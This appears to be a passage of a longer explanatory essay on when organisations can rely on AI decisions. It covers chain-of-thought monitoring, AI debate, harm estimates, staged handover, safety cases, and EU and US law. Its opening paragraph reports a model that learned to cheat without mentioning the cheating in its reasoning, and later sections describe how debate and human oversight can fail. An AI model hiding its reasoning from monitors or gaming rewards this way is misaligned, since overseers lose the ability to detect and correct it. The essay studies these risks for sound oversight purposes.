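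Models also seem to have limited control over what they write while reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow rules such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 61.9% of the time in its final answers but only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. This makes deliberate concealment less likely for now, but training can change that. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

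Testing directly for a suspected bias is better than reading explanations. A bank can change only the postcode in several hundred applications and see how often the recommendation changes. It should also run unchanged applications twice, because some answers will differ by chance.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. Suppose one system claims that a 300-page contract has no exit fee, and the other points to a sentence on page 212 that imposes one. The judge only has to read that sentence. The method works only if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend it.

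Debate can work for long arguments too. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, the defender states what the argument has established by the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half, halving the number of steps each time, so after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. In theory, a judge with limited time and two perfect debaters can settle a much larger class of problems than NP, including who wins a long game if both players make the best moves.

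Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Much of that gain came from quotations, which gave the judges facts they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Weak AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but not consistently better than when they answered alone.

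The advantage also depends on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) rated models with Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. It estimated that oversight by debate would succeed only about 52% of the time when the overseen system was 400 points stronger than its overseer.

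A more basic objection is that the honest debater may be unable to find the error, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument from many plausible steps without knowing which one is wrong. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say which half of the argument contains the mistake, so the halving procedure never starts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which the critic only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. The proof that this works assumes the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates, and it is not clear how many real arguments meet that condition.

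Debate also requires one side to notice the error. If both systems learned the same falsehood, the one assigned to attack it may not find the evidence against it. This risk is greatest when the two debaters are copies of one model. A judge who sees the attack fail may then trust the wrong answer more than they would have without a debate.

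## When is it reasonable to let the system decide?

An organisation can reasonably let a system decide when it expects the system to do less harm than whatever would otherwise make the decisions. The system doesn't have to be perfect, because the alternative isn't either. But making fewer errors isn't enough, because some errors do far more harm than others.

### Expected harm under the real alternative

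In this invented example, a city office decides 10,000 applications for emergency rent aid each year. An ordinary error is a late or slightly wrong payment and counts as 100 units of harm. A severe error causes a family to lose its home and counts as 5,000 units.

| | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 600 | 400 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 10 |
| Harm from ordinary errors | 598 × 100 = 59,800 | 390 × 100 = 39,000 |
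| Harm from severe errors | 2 × 5,000 = 10,000 | 10 × 5,000 = 50,000 |
| Total harm | 69,800 | 89,000 |

The system makes a third fewer errors than the staff but causes over a quarter more harm. Pan and colleagues express risk as roughly the probability of a failure times its average severity. For the staff, that is 6% × 116, or about 7 units of harm per decision. For the system, it is 4% × 222.5, or about 9.

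The result depends on how the office weighs the two kinds of error. If a severe error were less than 26 times as bad as an ordinary one, instead of 50 times, the system would do less harm than the staff. The result also depends on only twelve severe errors. If the staff and the system were equally prone to them, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 10 would still occur about 4% of the time.

Even rarer failures can account for most of the expected harm without appearing in any test. A fault that occurred once in a million decisions and did 10 million units of harm would add 10 units per decision, more than doubling the system's expected harm. A trial of 10,000 decisions would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason, and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

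The system should be compared with what the office would do without it, which may be worse than its best caseworker's best work. If staff take three weeks longer than the system, and the wait causes the average applicant just 2 units of harm, the total harm under the staff rises to 89,800 and the system becomes slightly better.

The office can also divide the work. Suppose severe errors happen only among the 500 applicants who face eviction within days. If staff decide those cases, the system decides the other 9,500, and error rates stay the same as before, the staff make 28 ordinary errors and 2 severe ones, and the system makes 380 ordinary ones. The total is 50,800, which is lower than if either decided every case.

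### Is a good record enough?

The office can estimate all these harms from past decisions without knowing how the system reaches its answers. People disagree about whether that is enough, especially for "black boxes", systems whose workings humans cannot follow.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend relying on computer simulations even though they perform far too many calculations for a person to check step by step. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, after one good cup of espresso, the next is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if a bad machine made the first one by luck.

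Durán and Formanek give four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. One is a record of successes and failures. Another is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world. Researchers can also test whether differently built models give the same result, or draw on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself. They add that researchers must have reasons to think these methods are reliable.

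In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and argues that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a 2016 program that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 face photographs. Its discrimination score was 0.954, where 0.5 is chance. When its developers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that its output justifies believing that anyone is a criminal.

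Durán is right about the program, but its record was poor, so the case doesn't show that a good record is insufficient. A conviction is only a proxy for having committed a crime, and about 39% of the photographs showed people who were convicted or wanted, a far higher share than in the general public. Durán also says that looking inside the program would not have helped, which is less convincing, since a list of the facial features it used might have made anyone doubt it.

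The philosopher Alex John London has argued that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. *"Just" accuracy?*, a paper on allocating medical resources, summarises his point that "opaque" decisions are common there and that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works. Lithium, for example, stabilises mood for reasons that remain uncertain. Convincing explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop it returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

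### The case for models people can inspect

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use models they can understand when the stakes are high. She calls it a myth that such models are always less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

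Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is equally accurate. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

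COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who can see what a model leaves out can decide how much to adjust for it. If the model is a black box, she may count the same fact twice or not at all.

Inspection can also reveal when a record is misleading. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved them. The prediction was correct for patients who received that treatment, but using it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The model had a record of predicting deaths under normal care, but none of deciding who needs that care. The hospital might not have noticed the difference if nobody could see how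 the model treated asthma.

Rudin rejects the common compromise of adding a second model to explain the first. If the explanation always agreed with the black box, she argues, it could replace the black box. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Experiments on human checking give the claim about accuracy only limited support, because explanations often made people accept wrong advice as well as right.

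Rudin's argument is strongest for scoring programs that use a short list of facts. An organisation that buys a black box for such a task should have to show that a simple model does worse. Her evidence doesn't settle what to do about language models. They work with free text and have no comparably simple substitute, so the choice is usually between a person and a system nobody fully understands.

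### Do people have a right to reasons?

A decision can be accurate and still wrong someone by giving her no reasons. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less respectful care, even if the system they rely on is reliable. He would allow black boxes only when patients are in desperate situations or when doctors can confirm the answer independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestions.

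Chan also considers London's example of lithium. One difference from a black box is that a doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient the diagnosis and how similar patients did in trials, even though she can't explain how the drug works. A doctor with a well-tested black box could say something similar: "This program has been right for 95 of 100 patients like you." That may satisfy a patient who wants to get better, but it gives her nothing to dispute if she thinks the doctor has her medical history wrong.

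Explanations matter more when a decision takes something away from someone. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires them when hospitals allocate scarce resources. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes over ending treatment often arise because families don't know whether doctors want to stop because they think the treatment can't work or because they want to use the resources for someone else. It adds that human decision-makers may give better explanations but less accurate predictions, so hospitals have to weigh explanation against accuracy.

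Human reasons are partly hidden as well. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the brain a black box because people easily invent explanations for decisions after making them. Some American bail judges became harsher after hearing an unrelated case of violent crime, and presumably none gave that as a reason. The paper also notes that a patient can at least question a human decision-maker. Language models can now answer questions too, but their explanations may not reveal what led to the answer.

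An organisation can often give the reasons that matter without explaining the whole system. If the rent office refuses an application because the applicant's income is above the limit, it can tell her the limit, the income it used and where that figure came from. She can then show that the figure includes income from a job she has lost. If the only available reason is a high score from a program, she can't check or correct anything. That is a good reason to keep the system out of such refusals, or to use it only to grant applications and pass the rest to staff.

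### Who answers for the decision?

Even the best decision-maker will sometimes be wrong, so accountability is needed as well as accuracy. Someone harmed by a wrong decision needs a person or organisation that must put it right and pay for the damage. Pan and colleagues warn against treating an AI agent as the accountable party. When a passenger brought a claim over false information from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

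Accountability requires a named person with the authority to stop the system, and records that let others reconstruct what happened. It does not require a person to make every decision. An official who has to approve hundreds of answers a day may take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. A manager who chooses the system, limits what it may do, reads the audits and can switch it off has much more control over those errors, even if she never decides a case.

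The model's developer, the software supplier and the office that uses the system may share responsibility, and each can blame the others after a failure. The office can prevent some of this by agreeing with the others beforehand who must report faults, who must repair them and who compensates applicants, and by remaining the applicant's point of contact.

### Handing over in stages

An organisation can automate decisions gradually. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks in which a person confirms each result, and keeping irreversible actions under human control until the safeguards have worked in practice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot, and stricter requirements as it gains autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant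 but unacceptable when acting on its own.

This is engineering advice, and neither group tested a gradual handover against an abrupt one. For the rent office, it could mean four stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence for moving on | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff, without seeing the system's answers | Expected harm on live cases is no higher than the staff's, overall and for the main groups of applicants | A severe error nobody can explain, or much worse results than in earlier tests |
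| Approval of each answer | Staff, after seeing the system's answer | Staff catch planted errors, and approved decisions do no more harm than staff did alone | Staff approve planted errors or stop opening files |
| Audited samples | The system, with staff checking some answers afterwards | Errors stay within the limit through busy periods and at least one software update | Errors exceed the limit, or auditors find a new kind of severe error |
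| Independent action | The system, within fixed limits | A smaller audit continues indefinitely | An alarm, an unexplained rise in successful appeals, or an untested change |

Silent running tests the system on current cases without letting it influence anyone. When its answer differs from the staff's, a third person can judge which answer is right without knowing which one came from the system. She should also check some cases where the system and staff agreed, because both may have been wrong. Finding rare, severe errors takes many more cases than finding ordinary errors, so the office may have to run the system silently for a long time or collect difficult past cases.

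At this stage, outcomes are missing for the people whom staff turn down, as in the bail studies. This stage also can't show how an agent that only simulates sending payments would deal with a bank's real replies.

In the approval stage, the office learns how people and the system work together. If staff overrule fewer answers each month, the system may be improving or the staff may have stopped checking. Planted errors help show which, provided staff discover them before any payment goes out. Since review can make decisions worse, the office should also have other staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. If the reviewers catch almost nothing, the office has already been relying on the system alone, which is no reason to move on to audits.

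Once decisions take effect without approval, auditors need to review a random sample to estimate the error rate, as well as extra cases from the areas where severe errors are most likely. The office can also keep assigning a random 2% of applications to staff, who decide them without the system. These 200 cases a year provide an up-to-date comparison between the system and people, and help staff maintain the skills they would need to take over.

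The same system can be at different stages for different actions. The office might let an agent send reminders by itself, require approval for payments and forbid it to close a file. Pan and colleagues want separate software, which the agent can't switch off, to enforce such limits. They suggest describing the agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving the agent no more access than an untrusted account. When the software detects a risk, the response can range from recording more detail to pausing the agent or cutting it off.

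Before each stage begins, the office should decide which results will send the system back. After a year of work and a public announcement, managers will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains in writing why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes how to adapt the method to AI. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The rent office might claim that the system causes no more harm than staff do. Its evidence could be the results of silent running, and its argument would have to explain why the applications in that trial resemble next year's.

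Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, which they call a reliability case. Besides the three parts of a reliability claim, it covers how the organisation will monitor failures and when the evidence expires. It is useful mainly because someone else can look for flaws in it. A reviewer may notice, for example, that the office tested only applications in English or that nobody has checked whether the emergency switch works.

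Lee and colleagues applied their method to a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Two people normally score each bid, but the new arrangement replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Because there are no correct scores, the researchers measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. On 200 artificial bids, the rate was 2.8% for a person paired with GPT-4o and 3.0% for two people. The researchers concluded that the new arrangement was no worse.

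The example also shows how a tidy safety case can claim too much. Its claim is that the process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as before, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. Consistent decisions can also be wrong, because GPT-4o and the human reviewer could both favour long, well-written bids from poor suppliers.

The acceptance limit is also unclear. Lee and colleagues set it at 5% but compare it with both the total inconsistency of 2.8% and the change of −0.2 points. If the limit applies to the change, the new arrangement could be inconsistent on 8% of bids and still pass. A reader can find these problems because the claim, the limit and the evidence are written down.

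### Monitoring and retesting

A safety case can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. When rents rise, a factory closes or a new law changes who can claim, the system begins to receive cases unlike those in its test. Engineers call this drift. The office can watch for changes in the applications, the share refused, the number passed to staff and the number of successful appeals. Pan and colleagues recommend weighting incidents by severity, so that many trivial ones don't hide a serious one. A more sensitive alarm detects faults sooner but also gives more false alarms, so staff may start to ignore it.

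The size of the audit determines how many people a new fault can harm before anyone finds it. The rent office makes about 200 decisions a week. Suppose an update introduces an obvious error in 5% of them, and auditors check 20 random decisions a week. They have a 64% chance of seeing the error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. By then the system will have made about 30 of these errors. Checking 40 decisions a week would halve that number. A fault that looks like the system's ordinary errors would take longer to find, because the auditors would have to notice a rise in the error rate instead of one strange case.

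The system itself can also change. Lee and colleagues point out that an organisation that rents a language model may not control when the supplier updates it. The office can ask the supplier for a fixed version and notice of changes. It can also run the same 200 old applications through the system every night. If two answers normally differ from one night to the next and then fifteen do, something has probably changed, and the office can return to approving each answer until it finds the cause. This test can't detect changes in the applicants, since its cases stay the same.

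After a change of model, prompt or tool, the amount of retesting depends on what the change could have affected. A new model needs a full test and another period of silent running. A corrected date format may need only a test of the steps that use dates, but small changes to a prompt can have unexpected effects, so it is worth rerunning the old applications as well. If a system modifies itself, Pan and colleagues would count each change it keeps as a new version that needs its own independent test. The office should keep the previous version ready so it can undo a bad update within minutes.

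### Reversible decisions and the right of appeal

The harm from an error depends on whether someone corrects it in time. If a correction happens with probability *q*, then

expected cost of an error = *q* × cost if corrected + (1 − *q*) × cost if it stands

Suppose a wrong refusal does an applicant 1,000 units of harm if it stands and 100 if the office reverses it within a week. If 80% of wrongly refused applicants appeal and win in time, the average harm is 280 units. If only 10% do, it is 910. The office could accept about three times as many wrong refusals in the first situation for the same total harm.

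A right of appeal that people cannot use in practice does little to justify relying more on an automated system. Applicants need to know that they have been refused and why, and they need enough time and help to respond. The person who hears the appeal must be able to decide the case afresh rather than just ask the same system again. Where possible, the office should also delay any harm from the decision until the appeal is over. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead made people disprove debts that the government had calculated wrongly.

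Appeals also reveal only some errors. People who receive too much money rarely complain, and those who don't understand the letter may give up. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the office still needs random audits of both grants and refusals.

Making refusals reversible can change the result of the original comparison, in which the system made ten severe errors and did more harm than the staff. If the office holds every refusal for two days and a caseworker phones anyone close to eviction, some of those errors will never take effect. If each error caught this way costs 100 instead of 5,000, catching four of the ten brings the system's total below the staff's, before counting the cost of the calls. Catching seven would reduce the system's total to 54,700.

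Some decisions can't be reversed, such as performing surgery, deleting an archive that has no copy, or sending a private file to the wrong person. An appeal afterwards can bring compensation at most, so any check meant to prevent the harm has to come before the system acts.

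## What do laws and official standards require?

The rent office chose its own limits for its system, but lawmakers could choose them instead. A law can set a number, such as a maximum failure rate. It can also require a process, such as testing a system before selling it, or give people a right, such as the right to have a person reconsider a decision. As of December 2026, AI laws consist almost entirely of required processes and rights.

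### Accuracy under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, public benefits and policing. *Article 15*, available on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to design them to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

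Article 15 therefore requires a process and a disclosure, but sets no numerical threshold. A buyer can hold the provider to the declared figure, but the provider chooses the metric, at least at first. In the invented example of the hospital letters, a program that missed 20 of 50 urgent letters could truthfully declare 97% accuracy. A regulator could object that accuracy is not the "relevant" metric for that job, but Article 15 doesn't list the figures a buyer would need, such as the share of urgent cases missed.

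The robustness rule is no more exact. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, without making clear when a provider has done enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings both in these provisions and in Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks, but it sets no minimum share of correct answers. The Act therefore has no accuracy requirement for a chatbot that people use to plan holidays, although Article 15 covers a hiring program built on the same model.

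### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

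Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their provider significantly changes the design. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore still be using an exempt hiring program in 2035 if its provider first sold it in 2027. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to redesign an old program, even when a redesign would make it more accurate.

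A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. EU laws often state a general requirement and leave the details to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

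The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and controls its work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that an early draft failed its vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC published the final version in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, providers have been able to use it since 14 October, following its citation in the Official Journal.

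Compliance with EN 18286 doesn't show how often an AI system is right, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything". A company can follow good procedures and still sell a poor program, although its records should make the faults easier to find.

The standards that would explain Articles 14 and 15 are further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the standard on human oversight as under development in July 2026. In February, a single draft covered both accuracy and robustness, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now lists a separate draft for accuracy. That draft isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy level, since the same minimum would make little sense for both hiring programs and heart monitors.

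CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work with an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it passes the first (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee deals with any comments in the next edition, so the first edition may contain faults that experts have already pointed out.

### American rules on evidence, medical devices and testing

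The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but some of its rules for particular fields deal more directly with whether an answer is reliable. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when someone offers a machine's output as evidence in federal court without an expert witness, for example an AI reconstruction of a car crash. The judge could admit the output only if it met the requirements for expert testimony. It would have to help decide the case and rest on enough data, and the method would have to be reliable and reliably applied. Output from simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, would be exempt.

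The party offering the evidence would have to show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. This standard of proof applies to the method, so a program doesn't pass merely because it is right 51% of the time. The proposal sets a process and is not in force. The federal courts' rules committee published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Several more bodies must approve such a rule, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

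The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those with AI that changes after approval. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has also allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan for an AI device describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

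Suppose a company wants to retrain a program on images from a new scanner. In its plan, the company could commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours in a separate set of scans. If it finds only 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. The law requires this process, but the 90% threshold comes from the plan for that device.

Regulators can use numerical thresholds when a task is narrow. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks images of the eye for disease in people with diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading them. Its trial had to exceed preset thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and it achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Those thresholds would not be meaningful for a program with a different task.

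The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives advice about testing instead of setting limits. In January 2026, it published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a test, run it and report the results. A second report, published in February, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Developers don't have to follow either document.

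### Numerical targets in older safety engineering

For decades, engineers have set numerical targets for dangerous machinery. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits the average chance that a system fails when needed, if it acts only occasionally, or the rate of dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously.

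| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the accident. Suppose the pressure in a reactor gets too high once every ten years, and the company will accept one explosion every 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most

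(1 ÷ 20,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 1 in 2,000 times

so it has to meet SIL 3.

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours also began with accidents. Records suggested about one serious accident per million hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. New aircraft were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

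(1 ÷ 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per hour

Testing can't directly confirm such a low rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and how the design combines them.

Even these fields apply numerical failure targets only to the whole function or its hardware, and they control software through its development process. Engineers can measure how quickly a part wears out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for developing and checking software, with stricter methods at higher safety levels. The aviation standard DO-178C does the same and sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, but no failure rate.

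### Why general-purpose AI has no such target

The reactor calculation needs three things that a general-purpose model lacks, one of which is a clear definition of failure. A shutdown system either closes the valve in time or doesn't, but an answer about a tenant's rights can be correct, incomplete, misleading or out of date.

The calculation also requires knowing how often the system will be used and what each failure would cause. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the next question will be about a recipe or a drug dose, so they can't work backwards from an accident as the reactor's engineers do.

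Engineers also need a design they can break into parts with known failure rates. A language model has no part that handles only drug doses, so they can't measure one part and calculate the rest. Its faults also resemble programming mistakes more than mechanical wear, because particular inputs trigger them. So the failure rate can change when the users change, even if the model doesn't.

The software tables in IEC 61508 advise against using AI to correct faults in systems at SIL 2 and above. Portail Qualité lists a broader international specification on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as still in development.

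A numerical reliability target can still apply to a narrow safety function built around a model. If an AI system suggests settings for the reactor, a separate shutdown system can meet SIL 3 whether or not the suggestions are good. This works when a simple device can recognise the dangerous outcome and prevent it. Nobody has such a device for a wrong diagnosis or an unfair refusal of benefits, so the law relies on people in those cases.

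### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, generally bars organisations from making decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law allows it, or when the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

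The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. When a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. Because the ruling depends on how the score affects the outcome, it prevents a gap in which the bank doesn't know how the score was made and the scoring agency doesn't have to explain it. The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". A bank that rejects 95% of applicants with low scores probably falls under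 it, while one that rejects 60% may not.

In February 2025, the same court ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The EU may loosen Article 22. A November 2025 proposal would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Britain has already relaxed its own version for most kinds of data, in a 2025 law that counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

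California's September 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions regulates the process by requiring a person to take part. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar rule in October 2025. How much such a ban protects workers depends on what that person must do, and it changes little if a manager can comply by clicking "approve" on a list of names. Separate California privacy regulations are clearer about this. They count a decision as human only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

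### Can people do the oversight that the law requires?

The AI Act goes further than the GDPR by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems in general. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which will apply from the same postponed dates as Article 15. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

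Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no minimum share of errors that the overseers must catch. It is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

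As with two AI systems, the second check helps less if both people make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both confirm 9% of them when their mistakes are independent, but almost 20% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Their mistakes are likely to be correlated, because a false match usually looks like the wanted person and both people see the same picture.

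Critics argue that people often can't provide the oversight that these rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and blame their staff for failures. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The experiments on human checking support much of this criticism, since reviewers often missed errors and sometimes made good decisions worse.

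Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object to how the Act handles automation bias. The Act asks providers to make awareness of the bias possible, but being aware of a bias doesn't guarantee resisting it. Some causes also lie in the workplace, such as too many cases and too little time, and providers don't control these. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the bias directly instead of asking for awareness.

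Part of the reply is in the Act's text. Oversight is meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including accuracy, so lawmakers did not expect people to make up for a system that fails them. Oversight also covers more than checking individual answers. An overseer who can't tell whether one refusal is wrong may still notice that refusals have doubled since Monday, and switch the system off. Defenders add that oversight makes particular people responsible and gives those affected someone to challenge, which matters even if accuracy doesn't improve.

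This reply works well for the power to stop a system, but less well for case-by-case review. Green warns that an official with too many cases to check properly may simply take the blame. A right to challenge a decision also doesn't require someone to have approved it beforehand, since a person can hear the appeal afterwards.

Green would instead require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system. The AI Act could come closer to this without an amendment. It requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and the unfinished standard on human oversight could define effective oversight as catching a stated share of planted errors without overturning too many correct answers. A provider would then have to test the overseers along with the system.
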